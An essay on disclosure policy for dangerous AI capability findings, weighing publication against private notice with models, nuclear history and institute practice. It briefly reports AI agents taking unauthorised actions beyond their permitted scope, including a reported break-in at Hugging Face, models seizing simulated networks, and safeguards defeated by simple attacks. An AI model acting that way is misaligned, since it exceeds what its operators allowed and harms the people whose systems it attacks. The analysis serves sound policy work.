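Two earlier frameworks help to organise all this. The first is from *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) by Peter Swire, an American law professor. Swire began with two slogans that can't both be right everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity", from computer science, and "loose lips sink ships", from a wartime poster. He proposed asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

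| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure does little either way | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

The Astra report belongs with open source in this scheme, since operators learn a lot from it and misusers learn very little. A general warning about networks, such as the Five Eyes statement, is also close to open source. A working method for making a pathogen belongs in the military box. A finding that a specific, capable open-weight model has weak safeguards is harder to place because it helps both sides somewhat. People who disagree about publishing it may only disagree about how much it helps each side.

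Swire also explained why secrecy works better for armies than for software. A hidden defence is most useful against the first attack. An army that walks into a concealed trap may not get a second try, but an attacker can probe a popular program thousands of times with almost no effort and learn from each failure. The same reasoning applies to AI models. Anyone can keep questioning a model that is on sale, so silence about its abilities won't protect anybody for long. Silence about an unreleased model protects people for longer, because outsiders can't probe it.

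Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe developed the second framework in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which is about whether to publish AI research. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they could understand and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also whether anyone will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

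A software company can usually fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines. Many harms from AI have no such fix, or could be fixed only if people and institutions changed how they behave. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers against assuming that disclosure favours defence just because it often does for software flaws.

Glasswing suggests the assumption can be unreliable even for software. Good solutions existed for most of the confirmed flaws, and Anthropic had the money to look for them, but writing and releasing them took months. The table below applies the same questions to the three kinds of danger.

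| | Cyberattack | Biological weapon | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act on a warning | Almost every organisation | A small number of specialists and agencies | Whoever runs the model |
| Main defences | Updates, access controls, monitoring | DNA screening, vaccines, drugs | Containment, monitoring, human approval |
| Time they take | Hours to months | Months to years | Hours to weeks |
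| Does a misuser learn much? | Sometimes | Possibly, from the details | Little |
| Can private notice reach most defenders? | Only through large suppliers | Mostly | Only if the developer knows its customers |

### A rough calculation

These judgements lend themselves to a little arithmetic. Suppose that attacks with a given model would do a certain amount of harm if nobody issued a warning, and call that amount 1. Publication changes it in two ways, which take three numbers to describe:

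- *g* is the proportional rise in the number of attackers, so *g* = 1 means that the number doubles.
- *s* is the skill of the new attackers relative to the existing ones, measured by the harm each does on average.
- *d* is the share of the harm that defenders prevent because of the public warning.

The harm that remains after publication is then

(1 + *sg*)(1 − *d*).

Publication lowers harm when this is less than 1, which means *d* is greater than *sg* ÷ (1 + *sg*). All inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a capability warning.

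Suppose a warning doubles the number of attackers, but the newcomers are only a tenth as effective as the existing attackers. Then *g* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, and defenders have to prevent a little over 9% of the harm for the warning to reduce harm overall. If the newcomers are as effective as the existing attackers, *s* = 1 and defenders have to prevent more than half.

Only the product of *g* and *s* matters here. A thousandfold increase in attackers who are each one ten-thousandth as effective as a competent attacker counts the same as a 10% increase in competent attackers. So a startling rise in attempted attacks after publication, like those the software studies found, doesn't settle the question by itself.

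More capable models strengthen the argument against publication by raising *s* for novices. The models that took over Zero Energy received only an objective. But AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, and the public versions have filters, so that result does not justify setting *s* near 1 today.

The sensible alternative to publishing is usually private notice, in which the testers tell the developer and selected defenders. Say that this secures a share *q* of the defence that a public warning would have secured, and attracts no new attackers. The harm that remains is

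1 − *qd*.

If publicity raises harm by 10% (*sg* = 0.1) and the defences it prompts cut harm by 30% (*d* = 0.3), publication leaves 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 of the original harm. Private notice avoids the 10% increase but secures only a fraction *q* of the defensive benefit. It leaves 0.76 of the harm if *q* is 0.8, and 0.85 if *q* is 0.5. With these inputs, private notice does better than publication only if *q* is above about 77%.

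That threshold rises with *d*. If a public warning could prevent 60% of the harm, private notice would have to secure more than 93% of the defence to do better. If a public warning could prevent only 10%, private notice would need to secure only 10% of the defence. The more harm a warning could prevent, the more protection is lost by leaving anyone out. When it could prevent hardly any, publishing mainly attracts attackers.

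*q* could be far higher than the share of defenders who receive the notice. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. Together they are a tiny fraction of the organisations that use software, but some of them write software that billions of people depend on, and one repair to that software protects everyone who installs it. *q* is probably lower for the defences on the Five Eyes list, because a supplier cannot clean up a customer's old accounts or rehearse the customer's response to a break-in.

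Private notice already happens in Britain too. According to a UK government factsheet, companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, and security experts work closely with the institute on cyber threats. The decision there is whether to publish as well, so publication should get credit only for the protection it adds beyond private notice.

Here is the arithmetic for each kind of danger, with invented inputs that fit the descriptions above.

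| | *sg* | *d* | *q* | Harm left after publication | Harm left after private notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Biological weapon | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Unauthorised action | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Publication does better for cyberattacks and unauthorised action, but for biological weapons it is slightly worse than silence. That last result is sensitive to *sg*. If a biological warning led to one-tenth as much extra harm (*sg* = 0.01), publication and private notice would be equal at 0.96. A short, general warning might well do that little harm, but one that included methods would do more.

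### What the calculation leaves out

An average can obscure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a warning raises the chance of a pandemic by one in 10,000, and the pandemic would do ten million times as much harm as an ordinary attack. The expected damage equals that of 1,000 ordinary attacks, which could outweigh everything else. In principle *s* could include this, since one newcomer in a very large number would be extraordinarily destructive. But nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so multiplying it by an enormous harm gives little guidance. For biology, this uncertainty is a reason to lean towards caution about details, whatever the average comes to.

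Publication also puts pressure on developers, which counts in its favor. Publicity makes software companies fix flaws faster, and an AI company embarrassed by a published finding may strengthen its safeguards sooner than one told privately. In the example where publication left 0.77 of the harm and private notice left 0.76, the extra pressure would need to remove only 2% of the remaining harm for publication to leave less harm than private notice. It can do this for a model that runs on its maker's computers, but if people have already downloaded the weights, the pressure can only affect the next release.

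The formula also assumes that existing attackers don't change their behaviour, but a warning that names a better model may lead some of them to switch to it. If this made existing attackers 5% more effective on average, publication in the same example would leave about 0.81 of the harm instead of 0.77. Private notice would do better whenever it secured more than about 65% of the defence. The effect is probably largest among moderately skilled criminals who have settled on one tool and stopped looking for others.

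The calculation also leaves out defenders' time. Stenberg spent hours on 19 reports that described no vulnerability, which left him less time for real ones. Repeated warnings may also weaken defense if boards that spent money after the first three begin to ignore the fourth.

Timing may matter more than any of this. A misuser can download a named model on the day of the announcement, while the organisations he might attack take three months to install an update. During those months the warning has already attracted new misusers but the organisations are not yet protected, so harm can rise at first even if *d* is eventually large.

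## Rival developers and states as readers of warnings

Like misusers and defenders, competing laboratories and foreign governments read capability warnings. Critics say these readers can learn from a public finding what they could build and how far behind they are. Even a laboratory with no criminal intentions can make the world more dangerous if it responds by developing the same capability sooner or with less care.

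A warning can prove to a rival that a capability is possible, which may be enough to start a project. It can show who is ahead and by how much, which may change how fast everyone works. It can also hint at how the leader did it, which saves the follower from trying methods that fail.

### The bomb and the book

Almost four years before Hiroshima, Moscow already had what has been called the atomic bomb's most valuable secret, that it was possible. That remark is why the bomb is the usual example of proof. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*, recorded in 2018, the Stanford historian describes how a spy in Britain passed on a report by British physicists in October 1941, which concluded that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and could be ready within two or three years.

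Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a project in September 1942, but Holloway estimates that it employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. That May, its leaders asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory.

After Hiroshima, Stalin turned the Soviet atomic bomb project into a crash programme and told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on it in some way, many of them mining uranium. The bombing's main effect was to convince Stalin that he needed a bomb immediately, rather than to show him that one was possible. A capability warning is more like the British physicists' report, a careful technical document that its most important reader ignored, than like the destruction of a city.

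On 12 August 1945, days after the atomic bombings of Japan, the American government published the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official account of the bomb project, now known as the Smyth Report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report to set a clear limit on what its scientists could discuss. Smyth left out the weapon's design and most of the chemistry and metallurgy, but readers could still learn which ways of producing bomb material had worked.

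Soviet printers had a translation of the Smyth Report in type by mid-November 1945 and produced some 30,000 copies, which Soviet scientists consulted when they met obstacles. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, later called the report's details invaluable to any country starting out, because they showed which lines of research could succeed. American officials cut from the second edition a sentence about a problem that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors, but the deletion drew attention to it. The Russian translators had compared the editions and kept the sentence.

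It is hard to say how much time the book saved, because the Soviet Union also had spies inside the American project. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen information, though more slowly. They were also short of uranium, which no book could supply. In August 1945 they did not know where they would get it, and Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

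Americans disagreed about whether publication had been a mistake. In 1947, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission called it a serious breach of security. Although Goldschmidt praised the details, he thought publication wise on balance, because total silence would have made the public eager for information and led to leaks.

### Knowing who is ahead

Shevlane and colleagues worry that a company that sees a competitor's test results before a launch may rush out its own model and spend less time on safety. Because dangerous capabilities tend to increase with general ability, a developer may also learn from the results that it is falling behind, and sacrifice safety to catch up. One policy they suggest is for developers to tell each other promptly about unexpected misbehaviour, but to report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold, and to hold other capability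 results until deployment.

They cite a mathematical model whose results are more mixed than this warning suggests. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, imagine two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. They make these assumptions:

- Each state has a fixed research capability, *x*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum.
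- Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the state's performance in the race is *x* − *s*.
- Only the winner uses the technology. It works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for both states.
- Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Watching the rival win safely is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* measures the enmity between them.

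The state with the better performance usually wins, but luck matters too. If *D* is the first state's lead in performance, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*mD*)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead counts. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 20.

In the model, either each state knows only its own capability or both capabilities are public. Openness has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to win. In the main worked example, where enmity is 0.9, openness is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is higher.

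The danger of a close race is clearest in the extreme case where even the smallest lead always wins. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at the gap in capability divided by enmity (*η*), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, the leader can be perfectly safe if the gap is 0.9. The chance of disaster rises to 50% at a gap of 0.45 and 90% at a gap of 0.09.

So the model supports the fear about laggards mainly when a developer learns that it is only slightly behind. Secrecy can cause the same recklessness in a developer that wrongly believes it is losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles in the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while they had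 40. A credible disclosure of the real number might have prevented the race.

Their example of the opposite effect is Sputnik. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but after the public Soviet launch in October 1957 he made it urgent, and an American satellite followed within four months. These cases help explain the model but do not test it, because each was chosen to illustrate one combination of secrecy and distance.

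The model also fits AI companies poorly. A state in the model learns where its rival stands but gets no help in building the technology, so the model leaves out both proof and hints. More importantly, the loser in the model never uses what it has built, whereas AI companies that trail still release their models. In the extreme case above, the laggard's safety never rises above 0.1, and this does no harm only because the laggard always loses. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the outcome too, risk rises whether or not capabilities are public.

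An official finding that a rival is well behind may be less calming than the basic model implies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a laggard waits to catch up before using a risky technology if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Neither condition clearly applies to China and the United States.

It is also unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, as most new AI models do. But a company can do very well without leading. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between their listing in January 2026 and late June, as GLM-5.2 came closer to the leading American models without overtaking them.

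### Two views from 2023

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues report in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that Anthropic said in 2023 it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. They recommend more of this caution about informing rivals. If 20 laboratories are all within three months of the leader, each feels pressure to cut back on safety, and even a mistaken belief that the race is close has the same effect. Withholding research also keeps open the option of publishing it later, which matters because publication cannot be undone.

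This reasoning depends on the leading laboratories being fairly responsible, as its proponents concede. It also applies more strongly to research papers than to warnings. Rivals can learn a method from a paper on training better models, while from a warning they mostly learn that a capability is possible and who is ahead. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in 2026 was therefore not necessarily a reversal of its old policy. But anyone who accepts the point about perceived races should also worry about warnings that reveal who is ahead.

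Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues for much more openness. Christiano had helped set up a team that tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he was one of Shevlane's co-authors. He would publish test tasks, detailed results and even small improvements in the design of AI agents, which is much more than a typical warning contains.

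His main argument is that people who underestimate AI models take too few precautions. A company that underrates its model will not guard it properly against theft, and may wrongly assume the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments respond to evidence of what models can do, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. He thinks a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce risk by tens of percent.

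He accepts that the same information may attract investment and give researchers ideas, but expects the effect to be modest. The people pushing progress fastest work with the models every day, so they learn the least from a published evaluation, which mostly informs outsiders. They already spend so much that more enthusiasm would add little. Researchers also often find the same ideas independently. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people discovered that the model did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

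Christiano also thinks that faster progress now partly slows progress later, because the easy improvements will already have been made. For AI agents, he guesses that speeding up progress by a day now slows it by half a day later. He also guesses that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once models are very powerful, so the half day gained later roughly makes up for the day lost now. That reasoning gets weaker as the dangerous period approaches, because less time remains to regain the lost days.

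His "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times the costs. He doesn't claim his case is complete, and his main concern is AI systems escaping human control, so the estimate can't be applied directly to misuse or to competition between states.

### What rivals could already read

The launch of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 supports Christiano's claim that developers learn little from official evaluations. Z.ai did not need a government to tell it where it stood. It compared its model with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, in figures that KrASIA reports:

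| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Any competitor could read these figures on launch day, a month before CAISI published its assessment.

Z.ai also hinted at its method. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the company attributed the whole improvement to post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. It had trained the model on longer and more realistic software engineering tasks, some resembling several days of a senior engineer's work. Like readers of the Smyth Report, rivals learned which approach had worked. This one didn't require an expensive new base model. The July notice on Kimi K3 contained nothing as useful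 to another developer.

CAISI, an official body, publishes estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones, a measure that a company has less reason to publish about itself. The American government's figure for GLM-5.3 was about four months. Such an estimate generally depends on finding when an American model first reached a similar level, so it varies with the tests chosen and with whether the comparison includes American models that are not on general sale. Leaving those models out makes the American lead look shorter than it is.

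In the race model, a four-month gap might be small enough to make both sides reckless. But without the official estimate, rivals would still have had Z.ai's own results, including a CyberGym score slightly above that of Mythos 5. The official estimate put Z.ai further behind than that score suggested. The Kimi K3 notice also showed a wider gap than a reader might have expected from a major launch. Official tests can provide the credible information that was missing from the missile race, although a government that publishes evidence of a shrinking lead may alarm its own developers into working faster.

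Rivals do learn things from some official results that they could hardly discover themselves. When AISI reported that OpenAI's newest models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, competitors learned what those models could do without their usual filters. Ordinary customers can't repeat that test. A laboratory that had doubted such an attack was possible now had good evidence that it was, and a result to aim for, but still no explanation of how OpenAI had trained the models.

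A warning about a rival's model may serve the business of the developer that issues it, as Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 could. But Z.ai released the model's weights, so others can test it, and the results from CAISI and Irregular broadly agree with Anthropic's. FrontierSWE, an independent coding benchmark, also ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.

Outsiders can't check the other half of Anthropic's comparison as easily, because they need the company's permission to test Mythos. CAISI isn't completely neutral between American and Chinese companies, since it is part of the US government, which is competing with China. Its findings are more convincing when a British institute or a private laboratory gets similar results. If Z.ai thinks they are all wrong, it can run its own tests on GLM-5.3.

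## Partial disclosure and what silence gives away

An institute with an alarming finding can withhold the model's name, the exact scores, the state of the safeguards or the methods, and sometimes it withholds the whole finding. Withholding a detail is worthwhile when misusers need it and defenders don't. Few omissions clearly meet both conditions. UK AISI has tried several kinds of omission since 2024.

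### From colours to names

UK AISI set out its first publication policy in February 2024, three months after its launch. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) said that the institute aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. The institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to reduce the risk of manipulation. Presumably it feared that developers who knew the tests would prepare for them. The policy gave no rule for choosing which results to publish.

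The first technical results came out that May. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covers five models from major laboratories, all already in public use, under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Most answered more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology about as well as human experts. The best solved over half of a set of hacking puzzles meant for high-school students but made almost no progress on university-level ones. Simple attacks defeated the safeguards of every model AISI tried them on. The institute gave each developer detailed findings on its own model.

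Despite the policy, the post explained a good deal about method, including how AISI graded the answers and how often its automated grader disagreed with human graders. Readers could therefore judge the quality of the tests, even though they couldn't tell which products AISI had tested.

For most of the next two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined test results from more than 30 models. The report's charts mostly show the best score any model had reached by a given date, and AISI wrote that it did not intend to compare particular models or developers.

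In 2026 UK AISI began to name models routinely in its reports on cyberattacks. It published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, then posts on GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. By then a pseudonym would often have been pointless. Anthropic had already publicly described what Mythos could do, and a notice about an unnamed open-weight model whose maker had promised the weights by 27 July could only have referred to Kimi K3.

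### What a hidden name protects

Hiding a model's name is meant to address the attention hazard by keeping misusers from learning which model to use. Replacing the names with colours only partly achieved this. Without any attack on its safeguards, the Green model complied with up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful questions, more than the others did. A misuser who wanted to identify it could have put a harmful question of his own to each leading model, since only a few laboratories were selling them in 2024. He hardly needed to, because the post also reported that simple attacks worked on all the models tested.

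Buyers lost more from the models' anonymity. A company that had built a service on the Green model had no way to know it, so it had no reason to add filters or change supplier. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers also didn't know whether AISI had tested the latest versions, so a customer who guessed the names correctly still couldn't be sure the findings applied. Journalists couldn't ask Green's maker what it planned to do. The developers had the findings privately, but they didn't face the pressure that makes software companies fix published flaws faster.

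Reporting results in aggregate hides more than replacing a model's name with a pseudonym does. The Trends Report says that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of another released six months earlier. Both buyers who care about misuse and people planning it would want to know which model was which. A warning that names a model is most useful to a novice when it also describes the model's safeguards, and I don't see how a public document could give that information only to buyers.

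Leaving out the model's name matters little to a hospital that only needs to install updates faster, but it matters a lot to a company that runs agents on GPT-6 Astra. If the company read only that some leading model attacks systems outside its permitted scope, it would know to be careful, but it wouldn't know that its own agents run on that model. Withholding the name in that case would do harm and bring almost no benefit.

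### Scores and methods

Leaving out exact scores as a precaution can make a warning more alarming. "Kimi K3 can complete a simulated attack on a company network" is accurate, but it omits that nine in ten attempts failed. That failure rate might deter a misuser, and it shows defenders that they still have some time.

A warning can disclose two kinds of information about methods. The first is working material, such as prompts, transcripts and the techniques that drew a capability out of the model. A misuser could apply these directly, and an organisation protecting its network doesn't need them, so a warning can reasonably leave them out. The second is the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. A misuser gains almost nothing from these, but outsiders need them to check the claim.

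In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and explain what goes wrong when reports omit the test conditions. A low score might mean that the model is weak, the testers didn't try hard enough, or filters blocked the answers. Some developers have reported results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Small changes to a test matter too. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. That made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who knows the published version can't interpret the new score unless the company documents the change.

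*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' recent reports with this standard. Two of the weakest areas in all of them were examples of the test material and detailed accounts of how testers got the best performance out of the model. These are the items most likely to contain something hazardous, so caution may explain part of the gap, though a developer can usually find one harmless question to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body see whatever the public version leaves out and vouch for it.

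AISI's stated reason for keeping its tests secret has changed. In 2024 it was worried that those being tested would manipulate the tests, a concern that would apply even if the tests contained nothing dangerous. The Trends Report instead withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

### Chemistry and biology

AISI has never been as consistent about biology as its recent posts might suggest. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint evaluation that named the model tested, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after its release. The evaluation covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. A summary by the news service MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), suggests that the published biology results were only the American ones. A month later the two institutes did the same for OpenAI's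 o1, and CAISI's account also named the four models used for comparison.

The Trends Report left the models unnamed in its biology findings, as it did in the rest of the report. It reports that the best models scored below PhD-level biologists in 2022 and well above them in 2025, and that they gave better advice than experts on experiments that had gone wrong. A health minister can use these findings, but nobody can learn from them which model to open.

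Disclosures about cyber and biology began to differ in 2026. The cyber posts name models, but UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two biology posts from 26 October whose summaries refer only to "leading coding agents" and to open-weight protein models. Two summaries are weak evidence of a policy, particularly as both studies were about how well protections work, not about ranking models. But the difference would make sense, given how few people need the details of a biological finding.

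The AI companies have written down a similar approach. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for the leading developers, and Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biological evaluation by who should see them:

- The public gets the research question, the general methods, results on public tests, the limitations and, usually, the models' names and the main findings. One sample question should be included, with any dangerous detail, such as the name of a virus, blacked out.
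- Trusted networks of agencies, researchers and other developers get the full account of the threat, the detailed methods and most of the interpretation.
- Only those responsible for fixing the problem get specific weaknesses in a model, along with training data and private test sets.

The sample question, with one word blacked out, seems a good compromise. An outside biologist can still see how hard the test was, and the missing word is the only part a misuser might want.

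The guidance is less clear about whether to name the model. It advises against drawing attention to a model that is both good at producing harmful information and badly protected. It supports naming a model if the results don't significantly increase the risk or if the public can already use it, since outside experts could then help. Later it says that nobody should publish the name of a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. These last two pieces of advice conflict for a badly protected open-weight model already on the internet, which is the case where people most need to know what to do.

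Four of the eleven items on the public list carry an asterisk, meaning their tier may change with the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because outsiders should be able to check a reassuring claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Both practices are reasonable, but if developers follow both, readers will notice that reports are long when the result is reassuring and short when it is not.

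### Redactions that readers can see

California and New York have put a version of partial disclosure into law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and breaking that framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The law also lets a developer remove material from the documents it must publish when necessary to protect public safety, national security, trade secrets or its own cybersecurity. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also allows redactions for public safety.

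Requiring a company to describe what it removes is better than letting it delete text without notice. The description makes it harder to pass off an embarrassing result as a dangerous one, although outsiders still have to take the company's word for which it was. But a marked gap also shows readers where to look. If a developer's biology chapter was complete last year and is missing a paragraph this year, something has probably changed. The sentence deleted from the Smyth Report gave readers the same kind of clue.

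Similar choices arise when outsiders inspect a company from within. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss arrangements that give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would always report privately to the company. For the public, the paper distinguishes four levels of reporting:

| What the public gets | Main advantage | Main cost |
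|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even that a review took place | Least risk of exposing a weakness | No outside pressure to fix anything |
| A statement that a review took place | Companies agree to it easily | Readers may take it for a clean bill of health |
| A summary of findings and recommendations | Less to write and to check for sensitive details | Nobody outside can examine the evidence |
| A detailed report with evidence and reasoning | Outsiders can find errors | More work, and more risk of exposing weaknesses |

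Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Such a statement is useful because it helps readers judge how much to trust the rest of the report, and it carries little risk because it doesn't reveal what was removed.

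Practice so far has been looser. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They described their methods, their evidence and the significance of the redactions, but their agreement let OpenAI remove any non-public information except a description of the scope and terms. A METR report on several companies left out some context without marking each omission.

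One option in the paper is an exit clause, which lets the company block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But if five companies host reviews and only one blocks the findings, few people would conclude that its review had gone well.

### What Flyorov noticed in the journals

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the result. He found no response, and he saw that American journals had stopped publishing new work on fission. The physicists who used to write about it no longer appeared in those journals either.

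Fission had been among the busiest subjects in physics only two years earlier, so Flyorov didn't believe that everyone had lost interest. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin that spring to urge a Soviet project. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers on fission so that Germany could not use them.

Flyorov's letter may not have achieved much, because Moscow already had much better information from its spies. But his inference was sound, and it took him an afternoon's reading. He could make it because he knew how much the journals used to publish, and because the missing papers were all on one subject. Someone without his training would not have noticed that papers were missing, because the journals still had plenty of articles.

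The physicists' silence still kept their results secret. Flyorov learned that a project existed, but nothing about how to build a bomb.

### Why selective silence informs

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of inference in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and may stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check any claim. They showed that sellers of poor goods can't pass for average by keeping quiet if buyers think through what the silence implies.

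The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose their models' danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own model's score and can prove it.

1. Customers at first assume that a silent developer has an average model, with a score of 50. Every developer with a score below 50 therefore gains by publishing.
2. The silent developers now all have scores between 50 and 100, so customers assume 75. Those with scores below 75 gain by publishing too.
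3. Customers raise their estimate again, more developers publish, and this continues until only the developer of the most dangerous model has nothing to gain by speaking.

In the end, staying silent reveals as much as admitting a bad result. This holds only if publishing costs nothing, customers know that the developer has a result, and they expect the developer to hide bad news. If any of these conditions fails, some developers with middling scores can stay silent too, and customers can no longer tell whether silence means a bad result.

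A testing institute has nothing to sell, and would hide alarming findings to protect the public. Its motive makes no difference to the inference, which depends only on how often it publishes each kind of result. Let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *a* the share of alarming findings that the institute publishes and *r* the share of reassuring findings that it publishes. If the institute has tested a model and said nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is

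*p*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

If 20 of 100 tested models are dangerous, an institute that publishes 90% of its reassuring findings and 10% of its alarming ones stays silent about 8 of the 80 safe models and 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. So 18 of the 26 models it says nothing about, or 69%, are dangerous. The table compares this policy with others, using invented figures throughout.

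| Policy | Reassuring findings published | Alarming findings published | Models met with silence | Dangerous ones among them | Chance that silence means danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide most alarming findings | 90% | 10% | 26 | 18 | 69% |
| Withhold half of everything at random | 50% | 50% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Publish mostly alarming findings | 10% | 90% | 74 | 2 | 3% |
| Never publish on named models | 0% | 0% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

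Under the first policy, a misuser who wants a dangerous model can choose any of the 26 that the institute hasn't mentioned, and the choice will be right about two times in three. When the institute withholds findings at random, an unmentioned model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the same as before any testing. The formula gives the same answer whenever *a* equals *r*.

Random withholding has its own drawback, because it names 10 of the 20 dangerous models, while the selective policy names only 2. A misuser needs just one, and would rather have a name than a 69% guess. For findings too hazardous to publish, the better policy is the one in the last row, which names no models whatever the results. It gives misusers no clues about which models are dangerous, and the institute can still report the general trend.

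The selective policy also reveals less if outsiders don't know which models the institute has tested. Suppose it has tested a random half of the models on the market and keeps the list secret. For every 26 tested models it says nothing about, 18 of them dangerous, there are 100 untested models, 20 of them dangerous. A model the institute hasn't commented on then has a 30% chance of being dangerous (38 in 126). But such lists are hard to keep secret, because developers like to announce that a government has tested their models. If a list gets out, the chance goes back to 69% for any model on it that the institute hasn't commented on.

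Real readers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people who received no information were not sceptical enough about what the other side was hiding. A novice looking for a hacking tool probably won't work out what a missing report implies, but analysts at an intelligence service will, as Flyorov did. Selective silence is therefore most likely to inform states and expert misusers, and to mislead ordinary customers, who may take the lack of a warning to mean that the model is safe.

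### Deciding before the results are in

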